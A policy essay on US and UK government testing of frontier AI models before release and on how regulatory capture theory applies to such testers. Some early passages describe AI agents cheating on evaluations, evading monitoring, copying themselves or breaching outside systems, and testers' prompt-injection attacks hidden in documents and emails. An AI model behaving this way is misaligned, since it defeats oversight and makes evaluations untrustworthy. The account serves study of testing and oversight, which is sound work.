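# Government access to frontier AI models before release, and how to keep the reviewers independent

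## Testing before release, in other industries and in AI

Pre-release access means that a developer gives a government or its testers access to an AI model before offering it to the public. American and British officials have had such access since 2024 through voluntary agreements with the leading developers. They want to know what a new model can do, and what harm someone could do with it, while the developer can still change, restrict or withhold it. Governments have reviewed drugs, aircraft, chemicals and nuclear plants before use for decades. Reviewers in those fields depend on companies for most of their information and on politicians for their powers and budgets, as do the people who now test AI. Keeping reviewers independent of both is largely a matter of how access is designed, and there is a long record of how the older fields have handled it.

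Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract without separate training for each task. Developers now often deploy one as an agent, a program that carries out a task by itself with access to files, the web or other software. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is no longer there. Before selling a model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. Because of these safeguards, one underlying model can reach different users in different forms. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, explains that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is the publicly accessible version of a model called Claude Mythos 5.

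### What testers look for

Most pre-release tests concern misuse. In cybersecurity, testers have the model try to find and exploit software flaws or break into a practice network. In biology and chemistry, they test whether the model could help someone make a weapon they could not otherwise have made. Specialists use the term "uplift" for the difference between what a person achieves with the model and what they would achieve with a search engine and some textbooks. The best way to measure uplift is still unsettled. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, is taking public comments on draft guidance for uplift evaluations until 22 February 2027, more than two years after the first government tests.

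Loss of control is a different worry, in which the model itself acts outside its operators' instructions in ways they fail to notice or cannot easily stop. It might evade monitoring, copy itself to another machine or attack a system that nobody told it to attack. In August, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Testing for such conduct is difficult because testers cannot assume that a model behaves under test as it would elsewhere. In slides from March, NIST (2026) mentions research on agents that cheat on standard evaluations to score higher.

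The same slides describe tests of how well an agent resists outsiders who try to hijack it by hiding instructions in documents or emails it will read. Government testers built a replica of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and tried these attacks. They also wrote a program that evolves new attacks by trial and selection, to measure how much effort it takes to break a given model. They did this because fixed tests often overestimate a model's resistance to an attacker who adapts.

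Testing after release can answer some questions better than testing before it, because users try things that no tester thought of, and the incidents that follow provide evidence a laboratory cannot produce. But problems found after release are harder to remedy. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it, though this disrupts every customer who relies on it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies.

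Before release, the developer can still retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards or limit who gets it. But the tester sees only what the developer hands over, has no record of real use, and works against a launch date on which the company has staked money. A bad result at this stage can cost the company sales, which gives it a reason to want a friendly or hurried tester. That incentive is much weaker once the product is out.

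### Five older regimes

Approval regulation requires testing and lets the regulator refuse release based on the results. New drugs are the standard example. A company that wants to sell one in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submits the results of laboratory work and of clinical trials that it arranged and paid for itself. FDA scientists review the data, and the company may not sell the drug unless the agency approves it.

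The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews aircraft by design. A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which certifies that a new type of aircraft meets the airworthiness standards. It supports its application with drawings, analyses and the results of ground and flight tests. The FAA issues the certificate, but the manufacturer's own employees make many of the underlying checks on the FAA's behalf.

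New chemicals get a lighter review. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts to make or import a chemical that is not yet on the agency's inventory. The company must submit what it knows about the chemical and its uses, along with any test data it has, but the law does not require a standard set of tests before filing. Since 2016 the EPA has had to make a finding on risk before manufacture may begin, and it can restrict the chemical, prohibit it or require more testing.

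A company that wants to build and run a nuclear plant needs licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It submits a long safety analysis covering the reactor, the site and the accidents that might happen there. NRC staff question the applicant, often over several years, before the commission grants or refuses the licences.

Unlike the other examples, bank supervision is continuous and has no release date. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation send examiners into banks to review their loans, controls and management. At the largest banks, some examiners work on the premises all year. The agencies can order a bank to change its practices, but they do not approve its products one by one. Bank supervision is therefore of little use as a precedent for release decisions. Its methods of access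 are more useful, because bank examiners have had to work out how an outsider can monitor a firm from the inside and what the outsider may do with the firm's secrets.

### From the first agreements to CAISI

No federal statute requires frontier models to undergo a review like the FDA's. The US government first gained access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. A 2023 executive order by President Biden led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. In August 2024, the institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set the terms on which the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute in suggesting safety improvements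 to the two companies. The American and British governments had agreed in April 2024 to cooperate on tests.

The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and American developers may still show it their models before release. The Trump administration had asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute early access to new models, but then reversed itself, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

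The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But CAISI kept the job of testing models. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." That list doesn't include loss of control, though "such as" leaves room for it.

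Lutnick also gave the centre tasks that are harder to reconcile with testing. It is the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and it represents American interests abroad against foreign regulation of American technology that it considers burdensome. It is a small office, with a budget of $10 million a year according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and it both examines the companies' products and defends them against other countries' rules.

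The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era of "super intelligence". CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The agreements with developers predate the change and use the name CAISI.

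According to the NIST slides of March 2026, a testing agreement gives the government privileged access to models before and after deployment, a confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service. The developer can use the results to improve its safeguards, and the testers can use them to improve their methods. The testing depends on the waiver because a developer's ordinary terms can forbid testers from jailbreaking the model (tricking it past its safeguards) and probing it for weaknesses.

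On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A Commerce Department spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda, so five of the leading American developers had by then agreed to let the government test their models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The announcement mentions assessments after deployment in the same passage and does not break down the total, so the number of tests before release may be well under 40.

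Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models are able to do without them. If a model refuses a request, the tester learns only that the safeguard worked that time, and a determined attacker may find a way around it. The May agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use secret knowledge about weapons or hostile hackers to write the questions.

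Much of that knowledge lies outside the Commerce Department. CAISI therefore chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who may take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024, who came from the Department of Defense (including the National Security Agency), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They covered subjects from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, more than ten agencies took part. According to the March slides, one of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to national security agencies for use in their own missions. So some of the people who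 help judge a model's dangers work for agencies that may want to use its capabilities.

All these agreements are voluntary and cover only the developers that sign them. The centre relies on tests after release for Chinese models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights the company published in June 2026. Congress has not given CAISI a legal foundation like that of the FDA or the NRC. A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST by statute.

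### Executive Order 14409

President Trump opened a second channel on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of the order, which instructs federal agencies, is about defending government and other critical computer systems against hackers. Only section 3 deals with the release of frontier models.

Section 3 begins by giving three cabinet members 60 days to carry out the work: the heads of the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency). They had to consult several others, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. CAISI does not appear by name, although Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that it plays a role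 in the resulting framework.

Under paragraph (a), the officials must develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and must set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the head of CISA and others. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so it can withhold them. Only cyber capabilities count towards the designation, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave real help with pathogens would fall outside the order, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to examine it.

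Paragraph (b) calls for a voluntary framework with three parts. First, a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. The order sets no time limit for this step, though presumably the government cannot answer without some testing or at least some results from the developer.

The order also lets a developer open a covered frontier model to government testers early, at most 30 days ahead of its planned release "to other trusted partners." People often misread this as 30 days before public release. Trusted partners are selected organisations that get a model early, for instance to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers can use the same model to find them. The order does not fix any interval between their access and the public's. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 September and to the public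 on 15 October, the government could receive it as early as 2 August, 74 days before the public does. If the partners were to get the model only one day before the public, the government could receive it at most 31 days before public release.

Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that allowed only three would still comply. Section 3 does not require the developer to wait for the results or act on them. Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure protect what the developer hands over.

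*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, also counted back from release to other trusted partners. Trump had been due to sign that draft in late May but called off the ceremony after prominent technology figures objected. The lobbying firm BGR reports that some in the industry had wanted 14 days, and it regards the signed order as much the same as the draft apart from the number of days. BGR notes one smaller change. The draft provided for direct consultation with the director of NIST, whereas the signed order routes it through the Secretary of Commerce, a cabinet member.

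Under the last part of paragraph (b), the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. This may matter more to a company than the 30 days, because it gives officials a say in who gets a powerful product first. The order gives no criteria for the choice beyond the aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening critical infrastructure, and no procedure for resolving a disagreement. A commentary in Just Security calls key elements of the section 3 process "undefined or inscrutable", and that seems fair on this point.

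Under paragraph (c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Lennett recalls that some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI". The order formally rules that out, because the NSA director can designate a model but cannot use section 3 to forbid its release. Opinions differ on how much this limit matters in practice. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who thought the voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called its voluntarism a fiction. Thierer's view gained some support within two weeks, when the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* has since argued that the scheme is voluntary in name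 only. The text of the order cannot settle the matter, because the working rules are in the framework. The administration finalised the framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had still not published it in September.

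## What regulatory capture is and how it can be shown

CAISI tests the leading developers' models and is also their main point of contact in the US government. An office with both jobs will eventually face accusations of regulatory capture. In their edited collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that observers use capture to explain almost any regulatory failure and seldom check the evidence.

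They define capture narrowly, as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the book's definition as covering regulation "in law or application", so a sound rule that officials apply leniently can count as capture. A single lenient decision does not count, and neither does a policy that merely happens to suit the industry.

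### What people mistake for capture

Lobbying is one way to attempt capture, but most lobbying is lawful and some of it is useful. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, notes that officials need the technical knowledge companies bring. The study counts influence as capture only when it produces a policy against the public interest. A developer that persuades government testers to drop a faulty test has therefore not captured them, because the public benefits.

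A shortage of staff can lead to the same lenient results with no pressure from anyone. Two testers who have a week to examine a model and miss something dangerous have not been captured, unless the developer lobbied to keep their office small. Technical complexity has a similar effect. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter report an argument by the political scientist Nolan McCarty. Regulators who sincerely pursue the public interest in a complex field may seem to favour industry because they depend on it for specialised information. The outcome may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

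Officials sometimes agree with companies without being captured by them. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the range of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep rivals off the air. Moss and a co-author, Jonathan Decker, checked the record and found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and reception clear.

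Political interference can also be mistaken for capture. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, was widely cited as an example of capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan's chapter in the book shows that industry did press the agency, but that voters and elected legislators also pushed it towards the industry and gave it aims that were hard to reconcile. Politicians may also press a reviewer to punish a company. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, treats this as the inverse of capture, with its own remedies.

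### From bought rules to shared beliefs

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Governments can hand out subsidies, control prices and keep new firms out. Each company in a small industry has a lot to gain from those powers, while each customer loses too little to organise against them. Politicians need votes and money, which an organised industry can supply in return. Stigler concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites this work in arguing against special rules for AI.

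Many of Stigler's followers inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss think this inference is far too easy. They also distrust an 1892 letter that scholars and senators have long quoted as evidence of capture. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". The letter records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, and does not show what the commission went on to do.

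Companies today want less regulation more often than they want more. When they succeed in weakening it, Moss and Carpenter call the result corrosive capture, which they think is probably now much more common than the kind Stigler described. In pre-release testing, corrosive capture would mean shorter tests, narrower questions or a habit of accepting the developer's word.

A company can also capture an agency by overloading it with information, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in 2010 as "information capture." American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and nothing stops a well-resourced company from sending far more technical material than anyone can absorb. Groups with less money drop out, leaving officials to work from the company's documents. A developer could do much the same to testers with a deadline by giving them thousands of pages of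 its own results.

James Kwak, another legal scholar, wrote about financial regulators who came to see the world as bankers did. In what he calls cultural capture, officials sincerely believe they serve the public by doing what the industry wants. They may identify with the people they regulate, move in the same social circles, or defer to them because they seem cleverer and more successful. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (2023), an ethnographic study of digital trade rules, traces how lobbyists' framing of the public interest passed into officials' own research and then into law. By then there seemed to be a consensus, and alternatives went unnoticed.

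Cultural capture is hard to tell apart from honest agreement because the official is sincere in both cases. The difference must lie in how the official came to hold the belief. Even knowing that may not settle whether capture occurred, since Wei and colleagues note that companies sometimes create the social ties involved and sometimes only exploit existing ones.

### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss require anyone who alleges capture to give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry pushed for that shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

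The hardest part of showing capture is defining the public interest. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, an article on how people use the term, says scholars have failed to find an objective way to identify capture because the usual definitions rest on a value judgement. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works reasonably well for drugs, where the law sets standards of safety and effectiveness. No federal statute sets such a standard for frontier models, so a critic of CAISI has much less to judge its conduct by. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 different goals.

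The cut from 90 days of access to 30 in Executive Order 14409 shows how hard capture is to prove. Capture is a plausible explanation, because technology figures had objected to the earlier draft and the industry got a shorter period. But proving it would also require evidence that the extra 60 days would have served the public, for instance because important tests take that long, and some reason to think that the objections persuaded the president, who may have disliked the longer period anyway. The definition also requires a pattern, and this was one decision.

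Even proven capture may leave a regulation worth having. Moss and Carpenter express this with a simple inequality. Let B be the benefits of a regulation without capture, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η (eta) the least net benefit that would justify having the regulation. Suppose that B − K is at least η, so that the regulation would be worthwhile without capture. Capture is strong if

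B − K − C < η

and weak otherwise. With invented figures of 100 for B, 40 for K and 10 for η, capture becomes strong once it destroys more than 50. Below that point the public does worse than it should but better than with no regulation, and abolishing the regulator would be a mistake. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture at most.

### How silence is bought

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled a bargain between a company and its regulator in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). The three players in their model are Congress, an agency, and a monopoly whose prices Congress regulates through the agency.

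Congress cannot tell whether the company's costs are high or low, so it has to offer terms on which even a high-cost company could survive. A low-cost company that passes for a high-cost one keeps the difference as extra profit. When the agency investigates, it either finds proof that costs are low or finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found nothing. The company would then keep its extra profit, so it will give the agency anything worth less than that profit in return for hiding the proof.

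The company cannot legally pay the official in cash, so it offers favours, such as a later job, which are worth less to the official than they cost the company. Congress can therefore prevent the bargain by offering the agency a reward for reporting damaging proof that is worth slightly more than the company's best possible favour. Because these rewards are expensive, Congress also changes the company's terms so that the company gains less from the agency's silence, but this weakens the company's incentive to cut costs. In the model's solution no favours are exchanged, but the public still bears the cost of the rewards and the poorer terms needed to prevent them.

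The same reasoning carries over to a government tester who finds that an unreleased model has a dangerous capability. Let S be what the developer loses if the finding comes out, k the share of that sum that can reach the tester as a favour, and H what the tester gains by reporting honestly, in pay, promotion and reputation. The developer can buy the tester's silence if

k × S > H

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a damaging finding would delay release by two months and cost the developer $100 million. Suppose also that the developer can pass at most 2 per cent of that, or $2 million, to the tester through a well-paid job a year or two later, and that reporting honestly is worth $500,000 to the tester. The job is then worth up to four times as much as honest reporting, so the tester withholds the finding.

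The inequality also shows what would change the result:

- **A smaller stake.** If the finding led to an extra safeguard costing $20 million instead of a long delay, at most $400,000 could reach the tester, and honesty would pay better. The catch is that some dangers may need the long delay.
- **Costlier favours.** Rules that restrict later employment might cut the share that reaches the tester from 2 to 0.4 per cent, which again leaves $400,000. How testers' later jobs affect their work is a question of evidence that the model cannot answer.
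- **A second reviewer with the same evidence.** The developer must now buy two people's silence out of the same $2 million. That still gives each of them $1 million, so with these figures a second reviewer is not enough. But if the stake had already fallen to $40 million, the developer could offer $800,000 to a single tester and win, or $400,000 to each of two and lose.

The second reviewer may help more than this arithmetic implies, because a tester who hides a finding that a colleague reports will look dishonest or incompetent. But both must see the full evidence, or the developer can buy off only the one who has the crucial result. Congress could also raise H directly with a bonus for damaging findings, as in the original model, though real testers might then exaggerate. Laffont and Tirole exclude that possibility by assuming nobody can forge proof.

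Their assumption that a captured reviewer hides proof also fits AI testing imperfectly. A model's dangerous abilities often appear only after skilled and persistent effort, so a tester who wants to please a developer can stop early and never find any proof to hide. A second reviewer would then have to repeat the work, because the first tester's results would not show what was missed.

Carpenter and Moss are skeptical of this line of theory. They say that a later book by Laffont and Tirole offers no empirical test, and that its models have limited application to the kinds of capture that matter most for public policy. The bargain model certainly doesn't explain cultural capture, where the official believes the industry's case and needs no payment. Remedies for cultural capture have to address officials' beliefs. Kwak's proposals include drawing on varied and independent experts and appointing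 "devil's advocates" inside the agency to argue against the prevailing view.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues did 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before any American, British or European regulator was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five people in academia or research, six in American civil society, three in European civil society and one at a British think tank. One interview was with a group, so there were slightly more than 17 experts. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each expert saw a list of channels through which companies can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

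| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund and shape research that officials rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select information about their models | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
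| Media capture | Influence officials through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, invitations or prestige | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt official processes | 1 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Coerce officials | 0 |

Five other channels each came up in three to six interviews: staff moving between government and industry, group identity, personal networks, influence over private regulators, and public relations. Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors.

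Most of them also did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. The counts therefore show where a small group of well-placed people saw influence early in 2024, not how often it succeeded. They provide little evidence about government testing, which had hardly begun.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion and calls on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Many of these would fail Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the list includes breaking existing laws, exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining of unfair rules, none of which has to influence a regulator. The results also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from the researchers'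 own collection, but in 3 per cent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. The two people who labelled each article chose exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 cases out of 100 before they discussed their differences. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and their catalogue is best used as a list of things to investigate.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one mechanism more directly. If companies win by overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their public comments should cite a lot of it. It counted the sources in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight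 times as many research articles.

The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That seems right for citations, but Wagner's worry could still be justified. The researchers excluded reports attached to comments as supplements, where a company might put bulky technical material, and did not examine whether agencies changed their policies in response to comments. A public docket is also unlike a testing agreement, under which the developer supplies the model and much of the information about it in confidence.

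### Whether pre-release review can escape capture

Capture is easier in AI partly because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Each has a large stake in how the government tests its models, and these companies are also the testers' main sources of information and among their most likely future employers. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared the situation to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few people who knew the subject well were independent of the industry.

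*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds that capture can grow out of ordinary dealings without corruption. When a field is complex and the company knows far more than the officials, it is natural for officials to defer to the company. Rapid change makes this worse, because what testers learned about one model may not apply well to the next, and the people best able to explain the new model work for its developer.

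Ball's evidence is more mixed than this suggests. He concedes that the American and British testing institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable staff. He also finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. He worries as much about doctors, lawyers and other professions, which might use a central AI regulator to hold back competition from AI. That would be a serious distortion, but it would not be capture by the regulated industry.

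Dickinson goes furthest, arguing that lawmaking for new technologies is prone to capture by the largest firms and that courts should in most cases deal with AI under existing general law. The record of other regulators counts against any claim that industry must capture pre-release review. Moss and Carpenter find that credible evidence of strong or pervasive capture is hard to find, and they cite earlier work by Carpenter, including a model of drug approval and similar reviews, in which large firms do better than small ones without capturing the regulator. Laffont and Tirole's model does not imply that capture is inevitable either, since firms can buy a regulator's silence only under certain conditions, which governments can change.

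There are two reasons to discount this reassurance a little. First, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, in its summary of Carpenter and Moss (2014), acknowledges that capture is difficult to demonstrate, so some of its apparent rarity may only reflect that difficulty. Second, the defences that Moss and Carpenter credit for the good record include judicial review, public comment and an attentive press, which do little to protect a confidential test under a voluntary agreement. Outsiders who cannot learn what the testers found cannot tell whether anyone softened the findings.

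Mehta recommends requiring officials to disclose private meetings and giving the government enough expertise of its own to check what developers tell it. Cutting off contact with the companies would not be a solution, because reviewers would lose their main source of information about a new model.

Under Moss and Carpenter's inequality, anyone who opposes pre-release review because of capture therefore has to show that companies would undermine the review so much that the public would be better off without it. Nobody has yet measured the benefit of reviewing frontier models, so the case for abolishing review is as unproven as most accusations of capture.

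## What the reviewer may decide

A government body that examines an unreleased model may have the power to block its release, delay it, or publish advice that the developer can ignore, or it may only be allowed to learn what the model can do. A reviewer with more power can better protect the public from a developer that would prefer to ignore its findings, but the developer then has more reason to put pressure on the reviewer, because an unfavourable finding would hurt it more.

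### Where existing regimes stand

Drug approval gives the reviewer the most power, because a company that has heard nothing from the FDA may not sell its drug.

A 2016 reform in the United States made companies wait for the EPA's finding before producing a new chemical. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the agency had 90 days to examine a company's notice and could extend this to 180. If it did nothing, the company could start production when the time ran out. Officials who wanted to stop a chemical had to act before then and justify their concern, often without test data. In practice, the EPA could easily delay a chemical but found it hard to refuse one.

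Car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover brakes, airbags, crash protection and much else. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve cars before sale. It buys some cars and tests them, and it can order a recall, so nearly all of its power begins after cars go on sale.

An agency can have some influence through advice alone. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes recommendations that airlines, manufacturers and regulators can reject. They accept most of the recommendations, perhaps because the board explains its reasons publicly and keeps a record of who refused.

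Executive Order 14409 only lets the government be informed, and section 3 does not provide for publishing the results. CAISI's agreements also let it advise the developer privately. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies three ways the order's voluntary scheme could leave gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

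### What approval regulation needs

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually want a regulator with a veto, but the FDA can also require firms to run tests. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step.

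The testing rules and the approval decision strengthen each other. Firms follow the regulator's testing rules because they need its approval. They also test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the firm would want for itself. Most of the cost of the regime therefore comes from the tests rather than the final decision. A law that made developers report test results but let them release regardless would fall outside the definition.

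Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make this work for drugs, and doubt that frontier AI yet meets enough of them.

The regulator must be able to define the product it is reviewing. A drug is the same molecule for every patient, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of people. Developers and their customers keep changing an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and each change can alter the risk. With Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a regulator would also have to decide whether it was approving the underlying model or one version with its safeguards. Drug law had to define its unit of review, and AI law could do the same, though people would argue over which changes need a new review.

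It must also know which firms to watch. Frontier AI comes closest to meeting this condition, since five leading American developers already have agreements with CAISI. But cheaper training could allow many smaller organisations to develop frontier models. The company that deploys a model is also often not the one that built it, and may change the risk without having the information needed to test for it.

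The hardest condition to meet is a reliable way to measure the danger. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong. They have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate its probability from large trials. For many harms from AI, nobody can assign a probability, and some may be ones nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial tests of AI models with the stress tests that regulators applied to financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

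These problems differ by type of risk. A tester can observe whether a model breaks into a practice network, so a veto based on cyber capabilities would have some firm evidence behind it. The reviewer would have to rely much more on judgement to veto a model because it might one day escape its developer's control.

The regulator also has to verify that tests took place. An American drug company must notify the FDA before it tries a new drug on people, and the doctors and statisticians who work on the trial also know that it happened. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers and leave out results it dislikes. Even the FDA has less control once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had completed 26. A reviewer who agrees to a release in return for later tests should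 expect that some of those tests won't be done on time.

Development itself must be hard to hide. The largest training runs need huge data centres, so the companies that supply computing power could help a regulator detect them. That helps little with models built abroad or models that become dangerous through cheap modification. A veto at release may also come too late. Unlike a rejected drug left on a shelf, an unreleased model can cause harm if someone steals a copy or the developer uses it internally. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run.

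The last condition concerns the institutions around the regulator. Doctors control who gets a prescription drug, insurers decide which treatments to pay for, and the drug industry has few enough firms to be manageable. Banks have compliance departments that produce information for their supervisors, and in 2022 American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners. The AI industry also has few firms, but it has very little of this other institutional support.

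Approval regulation may still be possible for AI. Drug approval took decades to develop. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let officials act against products already on sale, and Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn what they need to know about AI through lighter rules, but they acknowledge that a severe enough disaster might leave no good opportunity to learn from it.

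### The rival proposals of 2026

On the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for compulsory government tests without a government veto over release. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. It would cover what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. CAISI would then recommend improvements, but "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model. It would also publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a time limit for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

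OpenAI says it wants a government evaluator because elected representatives, not companies acting alone, should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI. Leaving each release decision to the developer fits awkwardly with that reason. A stronger part of the plan would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, which would give developers with government customers a commercial reason to cooperate.

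*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is the Institute for Security and Technology's line-by-line commentary on the blueprint of the same name. Khan considers the blueprint's review closer to advice than to a binding decision. A developer that released a model against CAISI's warning would face bad publicity and possible liability. Khan thinks that could work for most risks but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit after a biological attack cannot undo it. Khan also sees a benefit in avoiding a single government censor between a company and the public.

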